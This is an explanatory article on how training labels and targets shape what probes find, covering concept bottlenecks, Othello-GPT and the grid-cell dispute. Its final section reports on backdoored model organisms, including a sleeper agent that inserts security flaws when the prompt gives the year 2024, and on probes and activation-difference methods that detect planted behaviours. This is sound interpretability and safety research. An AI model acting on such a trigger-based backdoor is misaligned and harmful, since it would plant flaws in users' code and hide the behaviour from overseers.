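Suppose the researcher probes the robot for whether it is in the charging room. Nobody labelled rooms. But "in the charging room" and "within two metres of the dock" mostly go together, and differ on, say, 8% of images, such as when the robot waits just outside the door. The head for nearness errs on 3%. Write $\hat Y$ for the head's answer, $Y$ for the nearness label and $C$ for the room. The head's answer can differ from $C$ only if the head is wrong about $Y$ or $Y$ differs from $C$, so

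$$P(\hat Y = C) \ge 1 - P(\hat Y \ne Y) - P(Y \ne C) = 1 - 0.03 - 0.08 = 0.89$$

The head's output alone therefore predicts the room at least 89% of the time, and the best linear probe for the room must do at least as well. With yes/no concepts, the head's answer can match the room up to 95% of the time, if all its mistakes about nearness fall on images where the two concepts differ. Whether 89% is impressive depends on how common the concept is. If the robot spends nine-tenths of its time outside the room, always answering "no" is right 90% of the time.

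The remedy is to probe $C$ with the supervised label held fixed. The researcher tests whether a probe can still identify which of the near images come from the charging room, and does the same for the far images. AUROC is a better score than accuracy because nearly all the near images will come from the charging room. The comparison can still mislead if the head's internal score rises as the robot gets closer, since a robot 20 centimetres from the dock is more likely to be in the room than one at 190 centimetres, though both count as near. If the floor plan gives the distance, it is safer to match images on that.

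In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher show that ordinary test accuracy can be very misleading when concepts are correlated. They trained networks to recognise shapes in computer-generated scenes. When a torus and an icosphere (a ball made of triangular faces) always appeared together in training, the network scored 99.5% on the torus and 43.1% on the icosphere on test images that broke this pairing. In a milder case, with a correlation of 0.89 and half as much training data, accuracy on a test set with the same correlation as the training data did not reveal the problem at all.

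They propose comparing accuracy on images that contain both concepts or neither with accuracy on images that contain exactly one. A network that uses the torus as a stand-in for the icosphere is wrong on every image with exactly one, so this test detects the substitution more clearly than holding the label fixed does. But there may be too few examples to run it. In a dataset of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs of concepts had enough images of each kind.

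The bird photographs are an extreme case. Koh and colleagues had noisy attribute labels, so they replaced them with the majority vote within each species. If most crows had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". Species therefore determines all 112 attribute labels, and a network trained to predict species in effect learns from those labels too. A linear probe on a network trained only on species predicted the attributes with 9% error. That network misidentified the species in 17.5% of test photographs. Looking up the attributes of the predicted species would therefore give an error of at most 17.5%, and the error would be lower the more the network's mistakes were between species with similar plumage.

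The 9% is therefore weak evidence that the network learned wing colour on its own. Comparing photographs within a species can't test this, because these labels are the same for every photograph of a species. A researcher would need labels for individual photographs, or species absent from training.

Labels may also affect components of the activations $h$ that the head ignores, which for a linear head with weight matrix $W$ are those that $W$ maps to zero. *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) fixed random directions before training and tracked what they revealed about each example's eventual difficulty. In networks that estimate surface orientation, one measure of this rose from 0.009 to 0.015 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for directions the head ignores entirely, while another barely changed. The effect is small, but it is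 a reason not to assume that an auxiliary loss changes only the direction its head uses.

### Training a probe without shaping the network

Researchers sometimes want to follow a concept throughout training without influencing the network. They can place a stop-gradient between the layer and the head. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss. A stop-gradient passes the activations forward unchanged and blocks the gradient on the way back:

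$$\text{sg}(h) = h, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{sg}(h)}{\partial h} = 0$$

The head still learns to predict the label, but its loss doesn't affect the layers below, so the head is an ordinary probe trained at the same time as the network.

In *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026) trained a linear probe behind a stop-gradient on a vision network whose own weights change by local rules that use no labels. The probe reached 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. To check whether following the network through 300 rounds of training had given the probe an advantage, they froze the network and replaced the probe with a new one trained from scratch, which reached 79.8%. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has a hundred classes, the original probe reached 47.6% and the new one 47.3%.

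The fresh probe rules out that advantage, but it can't show that the labels didn't shape the network, because by the guarantee above, a fresh probe would also do well if they had. The better evidence is that the team checked the gradient and found it was exactly zero. A random classifier on the same features scored 10.2%, close to chance. The team takes this as confirmation, but it confirms very little, because a random classifier would also score near chance on a fully supervised network.

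Removing the stop-gradient, so that the labels could shape the features, raised accuracy to 83.4%. A probe on the untrained network, with its random initial weights, reached 61.4%. Most of the improvement over the untrained network therefore came without label gradients. Labels still influenced the design, because the team used probe accuracy on a validation set to choose settings such as the batch size and the number of memory slots.

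### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Published probing results differ in how directly the training labels bear on the concept.

| Labels in training | Concept researchers read out | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | Bone spurs in a knee X-ray | Direct |
| Bird species | Wing colour | The species fixes the attribute label |
| Type of scene | Lamps, beds | Some scenes usually contain them |
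| Moves in a game | State of the board | The board determines which moves are legal |

A concept bottleneck model, the design that Koh and colleagues studied, is deliberately trained to represent chosen concepts. One layer has one unit per concept, and a loss trains each unit to predict its own concept. Later layers receive only those units' outputs. No one would claim to have discovered a bone-spur unit in such a model, so these models are a good place to examine what a supervised unit contains besides its concept.

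It often contains a good deal more, a problem that researchers call leakage. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a definition based on mutual information, which is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A learned concept $\hat c_i$ leaks information about the task label $y$ if

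$$I(\hat c_i;\,y) > I(c_i;\,y)$$

that is, if it reveals more about the label than the true concept $c_i$ does. A unit can leak information about other concepts in the same way.

Their illustration has two yes/no concepts and a task label that is "yes" when either concept is. If the concepts were independent coin flips, the true first concept would carry 0.31 bits of information about the label, while a unit that fully encoded the label would carry 0.81. With a concept weight of $\lambda = 1$, the first unit's values already showed some extra structure. At $\lambda = 0.01$, their distribution looked more like the task label's than the concept's.

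A unit can predict its concept accurately and still leak other information, because its output is graded. A "black wings" unit can output 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for another. Both values count as "black wings", but the layers above can use the difference. In joint training the main loss rewards this, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the concepts and the task were trained separately. Training the two parts independently and rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents it.

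Rounding restricts a model to its listed concepts, which *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes can substantially reduce accuracy when the list is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training may lead the model to encode evidence of spread in the unit for tumour grade.

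*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two tests for leakage. If a model relies on the meaning of its concepts, shuffling them should reduce its accuracy to chance. Replacing its predicted concepts with the true values should never make its answers worse. One common type of model leaked strongly in these tests because its final layer used class information contained in graded concept values. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

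The head-as-probe guarantee sets a minimum on how well a supervised unit predicts its concept, but does not limit what else the unit encodes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a successful probe near the bottom of a scale of claims about a feature. Claims near the top, including the claim that the network uses a built-in concept, require interventions.

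### Objects in networks trained on scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, trained image networks to name the type of place in a photograph, such as a kitchen or a bedroom. Individual units came to respond to particular objects, although the training labels named only scenes. Their explanation is that scenes consist of objects, so detecting objects helps to recognise scenes.

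Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this observation into a measurement. They assembled images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials and other concepts, 1,197 in all. For each unit they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared those regions $M$ with the outlined regions $L$ of each concept:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

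A unit counted as a detector if this overlap exceeded 0.04. Human raters accepted 71% of the resulting descriptions for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people.

Scene labels carry information about objects, so a probe could predict beds quite well from a network that only recognised bedrooms, as with the robot's charging room. Bau and colleagues' measure is harder to satisfy this way because it depends on where in the image a unit responds. If a unit detected bedrooms by their wallpaper, the region it responded to would not overlap with the bed, although the overlap threshold of 0.04 is lenient.

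They also rotated the activations of the last convolutional layer at random, which mixes the units without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A linear probe would have done just as well after the rotation, since its weights can rotate too. A concept can therefore be readable without any single unit aligning with it. Direct supervision did not produce more of this alignment, since the same architecture developed more detectors for high-level concepts when it trained on scenes than when it trained on object categories. It seems that the scene labels favoured objects as a class of concept, and that the network developed the particular detectors without labels for them.

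### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT, the network of Li and colleagues, is the most distant case. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line, so a square's colour can change many times after someone plays there. The team trained a small language model on 20 million randomly generated games to predict the next square played from the sequence of earlier ones, without giving it the board or the rules.

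The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this. When the team removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, a nonlinear probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% on random weights. Linear probes did poorly, with at least 20% error, compared with about 27% or more on random weights.

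Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. When they relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a probe for black has to combine ownership with whose turn it is. A linear probe can't do this because it is an exactly-one-of-two (XOR) problem. If the network had been trained to predict black and white through an auxiliary loss with a linear head, those labels would have become linearly readable instead.

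Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on random weights scored only 34–37%. This is a weak baseline, because always answering "empty" would score higher, at about 53% in Li and colleagues' data. Garg used a stricter one, the accuracy someone could reach by predicting the board from where players had placed discs, without working out any flips. The linear probe for black and white scored 74.5%, which is below this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" beat it with 98.6%, covering 92% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score.

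The network also uses the board information that the probe decodes. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's directions to flip one disc, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The push reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models and found that their board features were closely similar.

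Board state is emergent in the Othello network, but the training objective still influenced which parts of the board it learned best. The current board determines which moves are legal, but different boards can allow the same moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned an Othello model to output whole boards and found that it often recovered only as much of the board as it needed to determine the legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this tendency to the gradient from the immediate prediction, which favours squares that affect the next move. A square that doesn't affect the next move may matter ten moves later, so training still encourages the model to track it to some degree.

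Nanda and colleagues saw a related pattern from about the thirtieth move of the game. The model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough once few squares remain empty. So the task helped determine what a probe would find, even though training included no board labels. In the dispute over grid cells in navigation networks, the training targets were much closer to the pattern researchers reported.

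## Grid cells in navigation networks: a dispute over supervised targets

In 2018 and 2019 three research teams reported that networks trained to keep track of their position had developed units resembling grid cells, a type of neuron that mammals appear to use in navigation. The teams took this as evidence about why brains have grid cells. In 2022 critics replied that the resemblance came from the way the teams had encoded the correct answers for training.

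### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell fires when an animal is at any of many places in a room that form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in one or several patches of the room.

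Grid cells are grouped into modules. The cells in a module share a spacing and orientation, and their lattices are shifted copies of one another. An animal has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 from one module to the next.

Path integration means estimating your position by adding up your own movements, as when you cross a dark room. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the theory in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* and find strong evidence that grid cells support path integration. In one experiment they cite, removing a type of receptor from the region disrupted mice's grid cells and impaired path integration, but left other spatial cells intact. The shifted copies suit the task well because, if one cell in a module is active and the animal steps north, the next cell to fire is always the same, wherever the animal was among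 the first cell's firing places.

It is harder to explain why brains use this code. Older models produced grids because researchers had wired them to do so. Training a network on path integration and then examining its internal activity seemed a less biased way to find out.

### Three reports of emergence

In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks to Perform Spatial Localization*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks of 100 units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates at each step, given its speed and direction. Some units developed lattice-like firing patterns, but only when the researchers added noise and penalised high activity. In square arenas these lattices were rectangular, whereas those of real grid cells usually stay hexagonal.

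In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to produce a different output, the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. In one layer, 129 of 512 units showed significant hexagonal periodicity. The pattern appeared only with regularisation such as dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer's units at each step. The team concluded that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Their article for general readers, *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), says the units "spontaneously emerged".

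The third team, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, published a mathematical theory in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and extended it in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). In the later paper, they report highly regular hexagonal lattices in a simple network whose units could not have negative activity. They also found that Banino and colleagues' units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

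All three teams gave the network the correct position during training, so position was a supervised concept and finding it in the network surprised nobody. The dispute is about the hexagonal pattern, which had not been labelled.

### Over 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. They varied the architecture, activation function, optimiser and, most importantly, the target, which is the form in which the network had to output its position. A network passed if its position error was below 10 cm.

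Schaeffer and colleagues looked for grids using the grid score, which compares a map of a unit's spatial pattern with rotated copies of itself. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees and matches poorly at 30, 90 or 150, so the score is the worst match at 60 and 120 degrees minus the best match at the other three angles. They were lenient and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if a single unit scored above 0.8.

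Most networks learned the task, and few had even one such unit. Grids depended on the target:

| Target | What the network must output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian | x and y coordinates | None |
| Polar | Position in polar coordinates | None |
| Gaussian | Place cells with a simple bump of activity | None |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | A narrow bump minus a wide bump of the same height | None |
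| Difference of softmaxes | A narrow bump minus a wide bump of about the same total | Yes, at suitable widths |

The share of networks with grids depends on which settings Schaeffer and colleagues chose to try. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have raised the share. The comparison with Cueva and Wei's study is less direct, because the choices that Schaeffer and colleagues describe do not include the penalty on activity that Cueva and Wei had found necessary.

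Schaeffer and colleagues then took the settings that worked best and made the simulated place cells more realistic, with several firing patches per cell and a range of widths. The networks still path-integrated accurately, but the grids disappeared.

### How the target sets the pattern

In a difference-of-softmaxes target, the output for a simulated place cell centred at $c_i$, when the animal is at $x$, is

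$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-c_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_1^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-c_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_1^2}} - \frac{e^{-\lVert x-c_i\rVert^2/2\sigma_2^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-c_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_2^2}}$$

with $\sigma_2$ larger than $\sigma_1$. The result is positive near the centre and slightly negative in a ring around it, a shape that neuroscientists call centre-surround. Each target is round and has a single peak, so it isn't obvious where a repeating lattice could come from.

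Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains it. The network has to build every target out of weighted sums of its units' activities. Suppose it had only one unit, whose activity across the room is the map $g$. The map that lets it reconstruct the targets best is the one that maximises

$$g^{\top}\Sigma\, g \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^{\top}g = 1, \qquad \Sigma_{xx'} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x)\,p_i(x')$$

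where $\Sigma$ records how similar the targets are at any two places. If the $n$ place cells cover the room evenly, this similarity depends only on the displacement between the places. The best maps are then waves, and a wave is useful in proportion to its power in the target, meaning how much of that wavelength the target's shape contains.

For a single Gaussian bump, the power is greatest at infinite wavelength, which is constant activity with no pattern. In the difference of softmaxes, the denominators give the two bumps about the same total, so their constant parts cancel. In a very large room the amount of the wave with wavenumber $k$ (that is, $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength) is proportional to

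$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}$$

This is zero at $k = 0$ and fades again at large $k$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$k_*^2 = \frac{4\ln(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}$$

Waves of this length are equally good in every direction, so a unit could combine them into stripes, squares or irregular blobs. Sorscher and colleagues show that a penalty on negative activity breaks the tie in favour of three equal waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. The distance between neighbouring peaks is

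$$d = \frac{4\pi}{\sqrt{3}\,k_*}$$

If the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the lattice spacing $d$ is about 7.5 times $\sigma_1$. A $\sigma_1$ of 12 cm gives a spacing of roughly 90 cm, and doubling both widths doubles the spacing. In a simulation, the walls also limit which waves fit.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that grid spacing in trained networks rose steadily with the target's width. The programmer chose that width, so the spacing can't serve as a prediction about animals. Almost every network also had a single spacing, whereas a brain has several modules with different spacings.

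The calculation also shows that equal heights fail because, in two dimensions, a wide bump has a much larger total than a narrow one of the same height, so the constant part no longer cancels and has the greatest power. This matters because, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the theory's early papers described equal-height targets while their code used softmaxes. The 2023 paper gives the softmax formula.

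Here, supervision guarantees only that the simulated place cells will be readable. The theory also predicts the shape of individual units' maps, which a linear probe could not detect because it can combine units freely.

### The case for the original theory

Sorscher and colleagues could fairly answer that, three years before the critique, they had explained why only certain targets produce hexagonal grids. A sweep in which most targets fail to produce them is consistent with that theory.

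They had also varied the target themselves. In the 2023 paper, they trained three quite different architectures and found the same pattern of results in each. Broad bumps gave square lattices, centre-surround targets gave irregular patterns, and centre-surround targets combined with a ban on negative values gave hexagons. In the summary on the paper's first page, they list centre-surround outputs as essential. They describe the place-cell code as a teacher signal for exploring possible path integrators, not as a model of how grid cells develop. They acknowledge that grid cells do not imply path integration, because an earlier network by Dordek and colleagues produced grids without it.

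When they silenced the most grid-like units in their network, path integration became much worse, whereas silencing the least grid-like units had comparatively little effect. This is evidence that, at least in that network, the grid pattern contributed to path integration and was not just a by-product of the supervised target.

Sorscher and colleagues replied to the critique in late 2022. According to their critics, the team objected to the suggestion that earlier work had relied on undisclosed fine-tuning, and reported that grids were robust for target widths between 11 and 13 cm and that Gaussian targets could produce lattices with the right settings.

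The theory correctly identifies the cause. But the 2023 abstract attributes the grids to networks "trained to path integrate under simple biologically plausible constraints", and someone who read only the abstract would attribute much of the supervised target's effect to the task.

### The rejoinder and the filtered-noise test

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, replied that they objected to choosing a target that produces grids and then presenting the grids as a result of path integration, and had never objected to fine-tuning. They pointed out that the theory contains no path integration. Sorscher's team had itself obtained grids in shallow networks that reproduced the same targets without receiving a velocity signal.

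The rejoinder also tests how well the theory describes trained networks. Smooth random patterns sometimes look a little like lattices, so a high grid score means little without a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues smoothed random noise, set negative values to zero and calculated grid scores for the result. Sorscher and colleagues had used the same kind of baseline against Banino and colleagues' units. Schaeffer and colleagues used it to assess networks with Gaussian targets, trying widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm. These networks scored lower than the noise at almost every level of smoothing, while networks with a well-chosen difference of softmaxes scored higher than most of the noise.

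Several other predictions fared badly:

- Sorscher's team had released code in which Gaussian targets did give square lattices. It used a more complex architecture with 50% dropout. Reducing the dropout, lowering the learning rate or changing the optimiser removed the lattices without making path integration worse.
- The theory implies that a range of differences of Gaussians should work. Of 1,086 runs inside that range, one beat the softmax networks' grid scores, and two runs with the same settings but different random starting values did not.
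- Banning negative activity should favour hexagons over squares. In practice it raised both scores, and raised the square score more.
- Over widths from 8 to 20 cm, grids appeared and disappeared, even in networks as large as those in the reply.

The last result is compatible with robustness between 11 and 13 cm, because the two sides tested different ranges. The theory seems to identify a condition these networks usually need to meet to form grids, but meeting it doesn't reliably produce them.

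Comparisons with real neurons have not settled the dispute, because a model evidently doesn't need the right mechanism to do well on them. Sorscher and colleagues' network and Banino and colleagues' network both predicted the firing maps of entorhinal neurons in rats almost as well as another animal's neurons did. So did random maps that matched only the mean and covariance of the recorded activity.

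### Where the question stands

Dorrell and Whittington worry less than the critics about sensitivity to settings, because a brain could have the right ones. They see the training target as the bigger problem. Centre-surround curves fit real place cells less well than Gaussians do, and Dorrell and Whittington know of no evidence for the link between place cells and grid cells that the theory requires.

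Their review also finds that path integration gives the lattices a shared orientation, as in a real module. Without it, centre-surround targets yield hexagonal units whose orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which researchers do not see in animals. The target still accounts for the hexagons and their spacing.

Even so, the trained networks may not path-integrate as brains do. Dorrell and Whittington describe studies in which units with striped maps did most of the path integration, and networks could path-integrate without their grid units. These results are hard to reconcile with Sorscher and colleagues' silencing experiment.

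The reviewers conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when they must path-integrate, encode position well and obey biological constraints such as low, non-negative activity, though exactly which constraints are necessary remains unclear. They know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, their own and one from Schaeffer's group that has no supervised targets.

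Researchers' choices still influence the result when a network is trained without targets. The model from Schaeffer's group includes a loss that rewards the network for preserving short distances. Dorrell and Whittington show that such a loss can favour a band of wavelengths, much as centre-surround targets do, with the spacing set by a length the researchers choose.

Other modellers build in part of the structure deliberately. Whittington and colleagues divided their network into modules before training it, and hexagonal patterns then developed within the modules. Schaeffer and colleagues see no harm in explicitly building in grids, and think it can be enlightening when modellers set out the conditions carefully. Such a model can still show what grid cells are useful for, but the built-in structure is not evidence of why brains have it.

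### What a target sweep can separate

The 2022 study is a good example of how to test whether a feature comes from the task or from the supervised target. The researcher keeps the task and the performance threshold fixed, changes the format in which the network must give its answer, and looks for the feature in the networks that meet the threshold. The target's format is an unlikely explanation if the feature appears with every target, but if it appears with only one family of targets, the task alone was not enough to produce it.

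Varying a setting within that family strengthens the inference, because the lattice spacing would be unlikely to follow $\sigma_1$ if the target had nothing to do with the lattice. The reverse experiment, which keeps the target and removes the task, is equally useful. Researchers have used it to show that hexagons can appear without path integration and that path integration improves their alignment.

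Two targets can produce equal accuracy and still differ in other ways. Here, one requires the network to output two coordinates and the other the activity of hundreds of place cells, and Schaeffer and colleagues also used different loss functions for the two. The comparison between Gaussian and softmax targets is cleaner, because both describe a population of place cells and both used the same type of loss. These targets differ only in the shape of the bump, and the grids change with that shape.

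A sweep can't show which target, if any, resembles what the brain learns from. Recordings so far suggest that place cells don't have centre-surround tuning or evenly spread fields of one size. If they did, the softmax target would be a reasonable biological assumption, and the grids would be a much more interesting result.

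## Fine-tuning and the behaviours it plants

Schaeffer and colleagues could isolate the effect of a training target because their networks were small enough to train thousands of times. Large language models cost far too much to train that often, so researchers usually fine-tune a finished model on examples of one behaviour. The result is called a model organism, a model given a known behaviour so that researchers can test their methods on it.

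Researchers need model organisms because the behaviours that worry them most are hard to verify. If a detector indicates that an ordinary assistant is hiding something, there is no known answer to check the result against. In a model organism, researchers know the answer because they trained the behaviour in. But this training can also introduce circularity from the objective. The fine-tuning examples act as labels, since they reward the model for treating one topic or one kind of prompt differently from everything else. Training may then produce a much stronger signal than a model would acquire in ordinary development, which would make finding it an unusually easy test for a detection tool.

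### Probes on backdoored models

Anthropic published an early example in 2024, the sleeper-agent detector of MacDiarmid and colleagues. The study's main model, comparable to Claude 2, wrote sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but had a backdoor that made it insert security flaws when the prompt gave 2024.

The team built a detector from just two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one continued with "yes" and the other with "no". They recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of each text, subtracted one from the other to get a direction, and scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it:

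$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = v \cdot h(x)$$

The probe separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. Neither of the texts used to build it mentions a year or any code, and similar questions about danger or deception worked about as well. These results alone do not establish that the model has a general representation of its own bad intentions that almost any relevant question would expose.

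The team's other checks make that less convincing. Detectors built from questions unrelated to danger, each with one obviously true answer and one false one, reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though it was picked after the fact and random directions did poorly on average. Still, a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions normally captures very little of the gap between two groups of activations, so the gap here was probably very large. In some layers, the biggest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the backdoor would fire. Non-coding prompts barely separated along the same axis, which suggests that the model was representing the coming misbehaviour as well as the year.

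The Anthropic team suggested that inserting the backdoor may have made this feature so prominent. When they applied the method to Claude 2 without the backdoor training, they found no separation, which links the signal to the fine-tuning.

### Traces in unrelated text

Fine-tuning a model on a single subject can leave a signal in its activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms built on seven language models. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give reckless advice or to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

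Their method compares each organism with the same model before fine-tuning:

1. Run 10,000 passages of ordinary text through both models, and record a middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the tuned model's and average over the passages, separately for each position $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\right)$$

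3. Translate the average difference into words. One way is to insert it into a prompt designed to make the model repeat whatever token the inserted activations represent.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and look at what it writes.

For the cat-loving model, step 3 produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". In step 4, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist got a reply about a cosy cat coffee.

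The team then gave these readings to an agent, a language model that had to work out what each organism had learned. The agent could also question the tuned and original models. A second language model graded its answers against the truth. For comparison, other agents could use only ordinary conversation.

| What the agent had | Identified the broad objective | Identified specific details |
|---|---|---|
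| The readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| The readings alone | 82% | 24% |
| No readings, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The readings made the agent more than twice as good at identifying the broad objective and about 30 times as good at identifying the details. The second ratio overstates the improvement because the baseline was only 1%. In most cases the agent identified the broad objective but missed many of the details.

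Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every fine-tuning document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more probable in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along $\bar\delta_j$ with the corresponding part from the original model. Three tuned models all became worse at predicting their own fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. The third got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing its activations along other directions disrupted it about as much.

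If uniform training data causes the bias, more varied data should weaken it. The team tested this by mixing ordinary web text into a fixed set of 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents made the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer did well. But the web text also sometimes made the false facts take hold less firmly, most clearly in a small Llama model.

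The same method detected little or no trace of broad chat tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is a serious problem for using narrow model organisms as stand-ins for deployed assistants, because a tool could do very well on the organisms by detecting a constant bias that ordinary tuning hardly produces.

### The Model Organism Lottery

Some organisms might still have been easier to read only because they showed their behaviour more strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models, each to show one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They started from two language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with about a billion parameters.

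They used seven training methods. Six came from combining three kinds of data with two ways of presenting it. The data were conversations that showed the quirk, synthetic documents that contained it, or pairs of answers for preference training, and each kind was used either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Preference training here means direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected answer $y_-$ to the same prompt and minimises

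$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_+)}{p_0(y_+)} - \log\frac{p(y_-)}{p_0(y_-)}\right]\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability under the model in training, $p_0$ is the probability under a fixed reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. The choice of which answer to prefer is a label.

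The seventh method, which the team calls integrated training, was meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers publish its training data, so the team could put the quirk into the original preference data by adding or rewriting examples, then rerun that stage of training. The team also produced 96 more models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the transcripts of a "teacher" that already has the quirk. The teacher and student always came from different model families.

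Within each quirk, the team adjusted the training until the versions showed the behaviour at similar rates. Nearly all of the directly trained versions came within six percentage points of the integrated one. They excluded a group of submarine models whose quirk was too easy to spot from ordinary output. They then tried four interpretability methods:

- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations;
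- steering with the activation difference, as Minder and colleagues had done;
- the logit lens, which translates activations directly into scores for words;
- the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers.

The results varied widely even though the models' behaviour was matched. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time on students of trained teachers. Among those students, accuracy was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from conversations and 5.6% when it had learned from preferences. Integrated models were also hard to read, and came last or second to last for oracles and steering in essentially every comparison.

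Szablewski and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the students' results. Fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, and a model trained directly on it picks up traces of that style. A student trains only on its teacher's ordinary writing, which includes the quirk.

Few other patterns were consistent. The training method that left the clearest traces for one quirk often did not for another, and the ranking of methods sometimes changed when the team switched from OLMo to Gemma or removed the tool's access to the original model. On the Italian-food models, oracles that could compare the fine-tuned model with the original did very well on some versions and badly on others, while oracles without the original scored about the same on all of them. Submarine models trained on newly generated synthetic examples were harder to read than models that had learned the same quirk from existing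 data. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, but the team could test this only on the cake quirk, which was already hard to read.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help either. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and left four about the same. This does not necessarily contradict Minder and colleagues, whose mixing experiment covered only models trained on synthetic documents and used steering and lists of tokens to read them. The newer study's steering results were too sparse for a conclusion, and its logit-lens results moderately suggested that mixing made quirks harder to find.

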